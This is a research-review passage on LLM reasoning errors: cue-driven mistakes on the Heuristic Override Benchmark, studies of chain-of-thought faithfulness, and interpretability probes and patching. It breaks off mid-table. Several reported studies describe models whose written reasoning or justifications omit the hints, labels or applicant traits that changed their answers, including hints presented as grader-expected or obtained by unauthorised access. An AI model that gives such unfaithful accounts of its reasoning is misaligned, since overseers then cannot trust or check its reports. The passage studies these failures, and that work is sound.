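To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday questions in which a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. The cues fall into four families: proximity ("only 5 minutes away"), efficiency ("the quickest way"), cost ("the free option") and names that sound right (a "gas station" for someone who needs a tyre repaired). The requirements fall into five families. The benchmark covers 15 of the 20 possible combinations, and names that sound right appear in only one of them.

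Of the 500 prompts, 142 are basic questions with a requirement that rules out the tempting answer. Another 141 are rewrites that remove the requirement, 90 vary the strength of the cue, 97 vary how openly the prompt states the requirement, and 30 are controls with no conflict. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times. They could write up to 4,096 tokens, enough to reason before answering.

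| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy on the basic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Overall accuracy on the basic questions was 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The models were less reliable than this suggests, since they answered only 69.3% of the questions correctly all ten times.

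Presence is by far the hardest requirement, but accuracy varies widely between models. Llama 4 Scout answered 29.4% of the presence questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1%. These questions may be hard partly because nothing in them looks like an obstacle, whereas a capability question might mention a 500-pound safe, which is itself a salient cue.

### Stronger cues and open statements

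If a cue triggers the answer, a stronger cue should cause more errors. Li and colleagues tested this on 19 scenarios that exist in three strengths. The car wash, for example, is either 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one, and it rose at each step for 12 of the 14 models. (An earlier version of the paper found no steady trend, but the newer figures compare only scenarios that have all three strengths.)

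The improvement doesn't show that models apply the requirement more often when the cue is weak. Most people would drive two miles anyway, so a model that used only the distance would also get the weak version right.

If models fail because they don't think of the requirement, stating it should help too. In the earlier version of the paper, a small hint raised the share of questions that models got right all ten times from 59.2% to 74.5%. But some of the benchmark's more explicit versions also change the question. In one, the car is parked at home and the question is how to get it to the car wash, which almost gives the answer away.

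Li and colleagues therefore built a cleaner paired test, CORE-100, from 100 revised scenarios. Each scenario has four versions. The first implies the requirement, the second adds a clause stating it (for example, that a couch is far too heavy to carry), the third instead adds a neutral clause of similar length, and the fourth removes the requirement with a single small edit. Ten models answered each version seven times with their providers' default reasoning settings. They chose between two options in a fixed format, so a simple program could score the answers.

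| Accuracy on CORE-100 | Requirement implied | Requirement stated | Neutral clause added | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.6% | 60.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 93.7% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 78.1% |

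Stating the requirement helped the weaker models most; the strongest had almost no errors left to correct. The neutral clause had little effect, so the improvement came from the content of the added clause. Presence questions were again the hardest family for most models. GPT-5.4 averaged 47% on them and 100% on each of the other four families, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right.

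### Correct answers without inference

A model that always recommended driving would correctly answer every question about getting a car washed, even if it didn't account for the fact that the car has to be there. Versions of the question in which the car isn't needed reveal this problem. In one such version from the original benchmark, the person is going to the car wash for a gift card, so walking is correct.

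Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these rewrites, though Qwen3-32B fell by only 0.1 points. Average accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.9%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 80.8% to 51.9%. Some of the correct answers to the basic questions must therefore have come from a general preference for the more cautious or demanding option. GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 87.2%, which suggests that it often followed the cue.

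These figures have two limitations. First, the rewrites differ from the originals by ten words on average, so they change more than the requirement. Second, another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the free-form answers. When Li and colleagues had two people regrade a sample, agreement was lowest on the rewrites, where one of them agreed with the model only 74.7% of the time.

GPT-5.4 also served as a grader on CORE-100. For 120 answers to questions without the requirement, the grader's notes still described the requirement from the original question. Its verdicts matched the simple program's on only 25 of these answers, compared with all 120 under neutral instructions. Qwen3-32B had received a note that the requirement no longer applied, so its errors were probably less severe, but a grader's notes can clearly distort the result.

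CORE-100 avoids both problems, and all ten models did worse on it when the requirement was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option in all 100 scenarios when it was required, and still usually chose it in 19 of them after an edit removed the requirement. For those 19, its original success is no evidence that it worked out the requirement. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the demanding option in both versions of 39 scenarios and the tempting option in both versions of another 19, so the edit didn't change its usual choice in 58 of the 100 scenarios.

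People show a little of the same caution. The raters who checked the scenarios chose the right action 96.5% of the time with the requirement and 90.2% without it. These figures are probably too high, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

### A requirement treated as one consideration among others

The car wash case suggests that step 4 of the shortcut account, that the model does not apply the deciding fact, is too strong. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash, and to a coffee shop, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The seven open-weight models they tested had to answer without writing any reasoning. A preference for walking to the coffee shop should fade as the distance grows, but there should be no preference for walking to the car wash at any distance.

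In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance much as it did for coffee, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. But the car-wash curve was 2.0 to 10.1 logits lower on average, so the purpose of the trip did count against walking. In most models, this effect was too small to change the answer at 100 metres, where six of the seven still preferred walking on all six phrasings of the question.

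Qwen3-32B is a typical case. At 10 metres, its odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. Over all distances, the curve for the car wash was an average of 2.9 logits lower, which divides the odds of walking by about 18. A factor of 18 would be strong evidence in most investigations, but the need for the car should rule out walking altogether. The model first preferred driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres, and it reached that correct answer largely because of the distance rather than the need for the car.

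Weighing a salient cue against the deciding fact has the same flaw as adding up scores for means, motive and opportunity, which lets a strong motive make up for an alibi. It doesn't always lead to an error. When the question was how to take a large purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance because the requirement outweighed the distance cue.

It is uncertain how much more weight the cue has. The earlier version of the paper estimated that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. In the newer analysis, the ratio falls as low as 0.5 for one model, depending on how the experimenters remove each phrase, and Li and colleagues now use it only as a rough ranking. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) could tell from the activations of two open-weight models whether the requirement applied, but this signal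 was only weakly related to the answer. This suggests that the problem is not a failure to detect the requirement.

### How training can teach a model to skip a step

It is hard to trace a large model's habits back to its training text. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) instead trained very small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had a problem, one written step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) The researchers replaced some numbers in the problems and written steps with random ones.

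A model can learn to get the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or directly from the problem, which takes two. When the steps rarely contained errors, the models learned to use them. Above a certain error rate, they still wrote a step but worked out the answer from the problem. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of steps, a model first used the steps, then became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the steps. When the problems were harder, the models kept using the steps at higher error rates. Training seems to favour the easier route until it becomes too unreliable.

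A further experiment used problems of the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, with arithmetic that wrapped around at 38. Some values of c gave a shortcut. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. Wang and colleagues also counted a c of 2 as a shortcut. They conclude that the models skipped the written step more often when a shortcut was available.

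The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. To detect skipping, the researchers replaced the written step with a random one and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Because any number times zero is zero, the answer should often stay the same on shortcut problems even if the model relies entirely on the step. Such a model would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems and 8% of all problems. The second measure, how often a correct answer follows a wrong step, has the same defect. (The paper's text also describes the first measure as lower on the shortcut problems, although by the paper's definition a higher value means more skipping.) The switch at higher error rates is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the shortcut problems.

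### From car washes to murder suspects

The shortcut account can be applied to crime. In stories, a feud with the victim usually goes with guilt, so a model would accuse the feuding suspect and give the alibi too little weight. Identifying who hated the victim is also easier than working out who was where, so training might favour relying on the feud. But this is conjecture, because none of these experiments tested whether findings from everyday errands or toy arithmetic carry over to criminal judgment.

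The car-wash question leaves the deciding fact unstated, whereas the file on Brandt includes the footage of Brandt on the railway platform. The nearest equivalent in CORE-100 is the version that states the requirement, and every model scored at least 95% on it. If the comparison holds, a feud should seldom outweigh an alibi that the file states plainly. It should do so more often when the reader has to infer the alibi, for example from the time on a receipt issued in another town. The charger task shows that stating the deciding fact isn't always enough, at least for models with separate reasoning off.

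The control without the requirement gives another reason to run the cash-box case without the footage, since a model may clear Brandt only because it avoids accusing people.

Several other explanations could account for the influence of motives and relationships. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of a feud with the victim | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Suspicion falls on the enemy despite an alibi | Errors increase as the feud gets worse and decrease when the file states the alibi plainly |
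| Crime stories | Suspicion falls on the enemy, as in fiction | The effect is weaker when the same facts appear in an insurance report |
| Whatever is mentioned is relevant | Suspicion falls on the enemy, but a friendship also has an effect | The effect is weaker if the file gives an innocent reason for including the detail |
| Gaps in safety training | The feud matters more than race or gender | The difference is small or absent before safety training |
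| Overstated update | Suspicion rises too much in an open case but much less after an alibi | Details with no probative value have no effect |

### Crime stories and the assumption of relevance

In *MuSR*, the culprit always has a motive by design, and a model trained on many such stories may well give weight to motive. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that hostile relationships disturbed reasoning more than race or gender did, and the bleach case, in which Kimi K3 supplied a missing motive.

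But in many detective stories, the victim's obvious enemy turns out to be innocent. An explanation based on stories could therefore fit a shift in either direction, unless it specifies which kind of story the model is imitating. It also doesn't cover product reviews, although motives and reviews may work in different ways.

The assumption of relevance comes from ordinary conversation, where people rarely mention things for no reason. A listener who hears about a feud therefore looks for its significance. A model that does the same misjudges why the detail is there, even if it understands the evidence. The product reviews best support this explanation, because criticism of the wrong product made models more likely to choose it, by almost as much as praise did.

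*Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* tested how models choose a pronoun for a person. When the prompt included a little uninformative context, the best predictor of the choice was the gender of a pronoun for someone unrelated, and associations with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared. Simple repetition of the pronoun could not explain the effect in 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

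Neutral clauses in CORE-100 lowered average accuracy by only 0.9 points, which counts against the idea that models treat everything as relevant. Li, Krishnan and Padman found a drop of about 7 points with neutral sentences, but they used a single model as the grader. Also, because a neutral clause favours neither option, a model could treat it as relevant and still give the same answer.

Hostile relationships had more effect than others. The mere mention of a relationship cannot explain this difference, but the assumption that mentioned details are relevant might, if combined with some knowledge of crime. A writer could mention in passing that a suspect was the victim's cousin, but is unlikely to mention a death threat without a purpose.

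*The Illusion of Robustness (2026)* suggests that some answers change simply because text was added, whatever the text says. Irrelevant context changed individual answers in both directions, so many of the changes cancelled out in the average accuracy, and the affected questions were mostly different for each model. If the changes came from a pattern that all the models had learned from similar text, more of the same questions should have been affected. Some verdicts that change after a feud is added might therefore have changed after any extra sentence.

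### Safety training

Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training has neglected relationships, which would explain their ranking of the details. But sound reasoning would produce the same ranking, so the ranking is weak evidence about training. The mock trial, the rewritten Reddit conflicts and the puzzles in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* also show that safety training has not removed the effects of race and gender.

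Safety training may have reduced these effects without eliminating them, or even overcorrected, since some models favoured Black defendants and women. But the people in the original mock trial were also harsher on White defendants, so the models may have picked up that tendency from human writing. Researchers could settle this by giving the same murder stories to a model before and after safety training. If relationships already had more influence than race before the training, the training did not create the difference.

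### A fair update that goes too far

The most charitable explanation is that models correctly treat a motive as evidence but give it too much weight. This would explain the direction of many shifts and the mock jurors' strong response to five accusers instead of one. Similarly, in the car-wash tests, the models combined two considerations but weighted them wrongly.

The cash-box case shows how much an exaggerated motive could distort a model's estimate of guilt. Suppose a model treats debts like Brandt's as 30 times as common among guilty keyholders as among innocent ones, when the correct figure is 3. Without the footage, it would put the probability of Brandt's guilt at 91% instead of 50%. With the footage, the odds are 1/3 × 30 × 1/100 = 1/10, or a probability of about 9%. The correct probability is about 1%, but 9% is still too low to find Brandt guilty. To reach even odds, the model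 would have to give the debts a ratio of 300 or heavily discount the footage.

An exaggerated motive alone is therefore unlikely to make a model abandon a conclusion that strong evidence supports. It is a much better explanation for a change of suspect in an open mystery. It also can't explain why reviews that criticised a product made it more popular, because the evidence there, though weak, pointed the other way. Nor does it fit the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, in which unpleasant stories affected two small models more in clear moral cases than in ambiguous ones.

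## What the written reasoning shows and hides

A model's written reasoning can help explain why a feud or a product review changed its answer only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it states what influenced the answer. Readers can't tell whether it is faithful from the text alone, because an argument that leaves out the real influence can still be convincing. Researchers therefore compare the text with the result of a paired test. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness as the match between how much a concept affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it.

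### Reading the reasoning alongside a paired test

Social scientists call the sorting of text into fixed categories *coding*. To code written reasoning for the influence of one detail, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the paired test and record how far the detail moved the answer.
2. Mark every place where the reasoning refers to the detail, including paraphrases, and note whether this is in the summary of the facts, the weighing of the evidence or the conclusion.
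3. Note whether the model calls the detail relevant, weak or irrelevant, or gives no opinion.
4. Decide whether the detail supports the conclusion, for example by deleting the sentences about it and checking whether the argument still works.
5. Compare the results with the measured effect.

This gives four combinations. The examples are invented and use the cash-box case. The file includes the railway footage only in examples where the model refers to it.

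| | The debts change the answer | The debts don't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned** | "Brandt needed money, so Brandt is the likeliest thief." Without the debts, the model accuses nobody. | "Brandt needed money but was an hour away." The model clears Brandt with or without the debts. |
| **Not mentioned** | "Brandt had a key and knew the office." Without the debts, the model accuses nobody, although this is true of all four keyholders. | "The footage rules Brandt out." The model clears Brandt with or without the debts. |

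The most worrying influence is one the model doesn't mention, because a reader who checks the argument about the key will find only true statements. Faithful reasoning can also be bad, as it would be if a model openly accused Brandt because of the debts despite the footage.

A paired test measures an average over many runs, whereas each piece of reasoning belongs to one run. Suppose a model accuses Brandt in 20 of 100 runs without the debts and in 50 of 100 with them, and the reasoning for 25 of those 50 accusations doesn't mention the debts. About 20 of the 50 would probably have occurred anyway, and the reasoning for those doesn't need to mention the debts. So in somewhere between 5 and 25 accusations, the debts influenced the model but the reasoning omits them, and reading it won't show which accusations these are.

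### Automated judges and the labels they don't mention

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two texts is better. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether labels on the texts affect these verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both at temperature zero, each judged 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark.

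Each text had a one-sentence label saying that it was new (2025) or old (1950), or that it came from a human author, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels without moving the texts. When the first ELI5 answer was labeled "new" and the second "old", GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. After the swap, it chose the first 42% of the time.

| Shift towards the label named first (points) | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
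|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These are net shifts, so at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 ELI5 verdicts must have changed when the researchers swapped "new" and "old". The smallest differences are only three or four verdicts and could easily be due to the choice of texts.

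The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict. In about 3,400 justifications across all conditions, they never named the label as a reason. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

Some of the labels' influence may be defensible. An expert's answer is more likely to be correct, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, though age is a poor reason to mark down a story. But a judge that relied on the label for these reasons could have given them in its justification. Leaving the label out is a fault only if the label changed the verdict, and most verdicts probably would have been the same with the labels swapped.

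The order of the output also limits what the experiment shows. The models had to give the number of the better text before briefly explaining why it was better, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Asking why a text was better also invites comments on its quality. The results show that short justifications written after a verdict can hide what influenced it, but they don't show what a model would write if it reasoned first.

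### How often reasoning models disclose a cue

Earlier experiments had found omissions in reasoning written before the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models tended to argue for "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues checked 1,040 answers in which GPT-3.5 or retrained versions of it had followed a misleading cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue's influence in 4% of cases when the user had suggested an answer or the prompt contained an argument for one, and never with other cues.

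GPT-3.5's false arguments could be quite plausible. Asked about an oil spill, it normally wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it wrote that the oil would break down and increase them.

Models trained to reason at length disclose more of what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" (or another option) to exam questions. They kept the cases where a model switched to the professor's answer, then had another model judge whether the reasoning described the professor's influence. Repeating the professor's opinion did not count. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The improvement disappeared with a cue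 that is awkward to admit, a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" When models changed their answers after this reply, they acknowledged the reason very rarely or never.

Chua and Evans suspect that older training methods discouraged models from disclosing such cues by rewarding reasoning that looked good. They had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses with the same answer, and it rated the response that hid the cue higher in 63% to 71% of the comparisons that were not draws. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for the scoring models that developers use.

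In the largest of these measurements, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), 12 open-weight reasoning models answered 498 exam questions with hints towards a wrong answer. They switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as judge, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate had little to do with how many parameters it used at a time.

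DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in this test. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which could have made the models more likely to mention them. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the cue and the test. None of these figures measures how often a model would admit that a suspect's feud had influenced it.

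People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. In a keyword search, the average model acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in its reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in its answer. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in 10,506 similar cases, models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, only in the answer 0.5% of the time and in neither 11.8% of the time, which leaves about 32% in both. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

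### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a model "acknowledged" a hint. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude.

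| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged (search and panel) | Acknowledged (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Answer the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |

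The professor's opinion illustrates the disagreement between Claude and the search and panel. The models nearly always mentioned the opinion, but in many cases Claude did not judge that their reasoning relied on it. In 883 cases only the search and panel found acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

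κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases. One found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and the other in 53.9%, so they would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

The rates for the model's supposed earlier answer may also be low because some of the switches happened by chance. Only about 11% of the runs with this hint switched to the suggested answer, and Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason. If 2% of these runs switched to the suggested answer by chance, about 120 of the 650 cases would have had no influence to disclose. Removing them would raise Claude's figure from 35.5% to at most 44%, still the lowest in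 the table.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it. The reasoning would then contain the argument that decided the answer but not the opinion that prompted the model to look for it. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint only when checking its answer, without having used it to reach that answer, so counting mentions can understate or overstate a hint's influence.

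### Hidden factors in loan and hiring decisions

Exam hints are unlike the details in most real cases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. They used a language model to propose factors that might matter, then created two versions of each application that differed in one factor. Each of seven models judged the applications and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers called a factor hidden if it shifted a model's decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

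One sentence about an applicant's religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Neither response cited religion as a factor.

Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Some of those decisions changed by chance, so this figure isn't the rate at which Claude disclosed religion's influence. The published significance level implies that roughly 350 of 2,500 pairs changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The difference means that religion must have caused at least 90 or so of the changes, but Claude cited it in about 44. On this rough estimate, Claude didn't cite religion in at least half of the decisions that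 religion changed.

The two ways of treating the debt ratio also show why reading the reasoning alone may not reveal an influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of which looks wrong. The paper investigates this by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and measuring how each stretch of text changes the final answers.

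Arcuschin and colleagues count a model as citing a fact from the application if it calls the fact "not a factor", but not if it only restates it. This rule suits a search for influences that a model never discusses, but it can make a biased model look transparent. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds and, in loan decisions, described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Of 30 hidden factors found in the other six models, the study left 10 off Grok's list because Grok had mentioned them and 17 because their effect was not significant. Grok's comments on the 10 it mentioned do not show whether its decisions were fair. The models that Lee and colleagues tested on murder stories also called a relationship irrelevant after it had affected their conclusions.

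The coding was fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 samples and reached a kappa of 0.737. The language model that did the coding in the main experiments agreed with their consensus 84% of the time. The team also tested the whole procedure on biases they had planted in Gemma-3-27B through its instructions. The procedure found 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep secret and correctly excluded all those it was told to state.

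### Conceding that a passage is weak evidence

In the experiments on workplace choices, Zheng and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's separate reasoning, or "thinking", and read 48 examples of it. For each of the 24 tasks, they read one example written after a good account and one written after a bad account. In all 48, the model used the account to support the recommended action. In 25, it first conceded a limitation, such as that the account showed only a correlation or that other cases had turned out differently.

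In one task, an arts centre had to decide whether to have a caption sheet proofread a second time. The model had read an account of small publications that did well with a single proofreading. It noted that circumstances varied and that the account set no strict rule, but then recommended publishing because the historical record supported one proofreading.

Calling evidence weak and still using it is not contradictory, especially when a task offers little else to go on. But admitting the weakness should limit how much the evidence counts, and the paired test suggests that it didn't. The table gives the share of less cautious choices.

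| Qwen3-32B | No passage | After bad account | After good account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 39.4% | 15.0% | 70.6% |
| Thinking on | 33.3% | 3.1% | 88.1% |

Turning thinking on increased the effect of good accounts by 23.5 points, from 31.3 to 54.8. The effect of bad accounts grew by only 5.8 points, and the confidence interval for that change includes zero. But with thinking on, the rate started at 33.3%, and bad accounts could hardly have lowered it further. Both kinds of account changed the odds by a factor of about 3.7 with thinking off and about 15 with it on, although these factors are rough because they were calculated from averages over different tasks.

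The examples of reasoning can't show what caused the increase, because Zheng and colleagues did not select them at random and, as they point out, the written reasoning does not establish what caused the choices. In another example, the model was deciding whether to recheck a new position before adding it to an organisational chart. It justified a second check by claiming that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the bad account, which is not stated in either text. But it also chose to recheck in the matching run without the account, so this prominent, mistaken argument may not have affected its choice. In one case, the model recommended one option in its reasoning and gave the other as its final answer.

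Thinking does not always increase the influence of background context. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models evaluate sources and found that the models failed to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, whether thinking was on or off. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to unpleasant stories placed before clear moral choices. This result may differ from the arts centre's because the moral choices contained a deciding fact that the model could find by reasoning, such as a victim's need for help. The arts centre's choices contained no such fact, so the model had little to reason about except the passage.

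## What internal activations show

A language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so some researchers look for the influence inside the model. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token and passes it on to the next layer. The last layer's activations for the final token determine the probabilities of the next token. Anything in a case file that affects the answer has to do so through these activations, but researchers must work out what they represent before using them to explain why a verdict changed.

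Researchers have four main ways of doing this:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a suspect has a motive. It can prove that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.
- *Attention masking* stops the model from drawing on one sentence when it processes later ones. It can prove that the later text depends on that sentence, but not whether it should.
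- *Steering* adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations, such as one that usually accompanies angry text. It can prove that the pattern is able to change an answer, but not that it does so when nobody adds it.
- *Activation patching* replaces some of the activations from one version of a case with those from another. A changed answer proves that the replaced numbers carry something that matters, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, which may reach the answer by another route.

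A model that has read Brandt's favourite colour in the case file probably represents it somewhere in its activations, whatever verdict it gives. Recovering the colour with a probe therefore doesn't by itself show that it affected the verdict.

### A verdict after every sentence

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied several of these ideas to criminal cases in a five-day project, which they described on the forum LessWrong. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 indictments with ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, reasoned about each one in writing and answered "guilty" or "innocent". In one case, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it, unless the defence rebuts this. Brooks says he bought in bulk for a discount and uses 3 to 4 grams a day, so 47 grams would last him about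 two weeks.

To track which verdict the model favoured, the experimenters cut off its reasoning after each sentence, inserted "VERDICT:" and subtracted the logit for "guilty" from the logit for "innocent". The difference moved sharply towards guilty after the model wrote that the quantity was high and that Brooks had paraphernalia. It returned to neutral after the next sentence, which gave his explanation that the scale was for dieting and the bags were for food.

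Large shifts could occur even in the final sentences, and some reversed the model's leaning. According to the post's summary, models often changed their minds late, but the detailed results show only that this can happen and give no rate. JeaniceK and colleagues see the shifts as a sign that the model sometimes deliberates, instead of deciding early and then justifying the decision. But the forced verdict may mostly reflect whichever sentence the model has just written. In the simplified Polish cases, people and GPT models gave extra weight to the last thing they read, and something similar could happen here. Reordering the sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

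The experimenters also trained probes on 16 cases to predict this reading from the activations, without forcing a verdict, and tested them on other cases. The best type of probe got the direction of the leaning right for 95% of sentences, while simple linear probes reached 85% at most. Some of the failed probes scored between 23% and 33%, apparently because they gave the same verdict almost every time. If so, always giving the opposite verdict would have scored about 67% to 77%, which is a better baseline than 50%. The best probe still clearly beats it. The probes gave mixed to poor results on judgments outside criminal law, so they may have learned something particular to these cases.

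JeaniceK and colleagues tested which facts the reasoning depends on by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. Deletion is a simpler substitute for attention masking, but it also shifts the position of all later text. Deleting a fact from the indictment mainly affected the sentences that repeated it. The equivalent in the cash-box case would be that deleting Brandt's debts from the file mostly changes the model's sentence saying that he is in debt.

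The fact may still influence the model after the original is deleted, because once the model has restated it, later sentences can draw on the restatement. A better test would delete both the original and the restatement, but there wasn't time to run that test during the project.

The experimenters replaced single sentences in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and let the model continue. The verdict changed most often when the replaced sentence recalled facts of the case rather than planned the argument. A separate analysis, illustrated with the much smaller Qwen 1.5B, compared each sentence's influence with the attention it received from the rest of the reasoning. The correlation was 0.23, which means that attention accounted for only about 5% of the variation in influence and is a poor guide to what decides a model's verdict.

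### Patching in a requirement

The everyday questions in the Heuristic Override Benchmark have correct answers, so they can show whether a model overlooked a deciding fact. The cocaine case can't, because it has no correct verdict. Li, Krishnan and Padman used 100 of the benchmark's scenarios to study why a model recommends walking to the car wash. Either the model's activations contain no sign that the car has to be there, or they contain one that has too little effect on the answer.

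The study examined Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-14B answered 76.2% of the questions correctly when the requirement applied and 76.5% when an edit had removed it, so it had no general leaning toward applying or overlooking the requirement. GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.5% and 86.8%, so it tended to overlook the requirement. These figures contradict a passage in the paper that describes the two models as failing in opposite ways. The study did not look inside any model that tended to act on a requirement that no longer applied.

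The patching procedure has four steps:

1. Run the version of a question that states the requirement openly, and save the activations of the final token at one layer. The experimenters chose the layer where their probe was most accurate, which was layer 27 in Qwen3-14B and layer 20 in GPT-OSS-20B.
2. Run the version that only implies the requirement, and overwrite the final token's activations at that layer with the saved ones.
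3. Measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer over the tempting one has changed.
4. Do the same with the version from which the requirement has been removed, where the patch should make little difference.

The unit is the nat, which works like the logit differences used earlier. A rise of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The experimenters set a threshold for each test in advance:

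| Test | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
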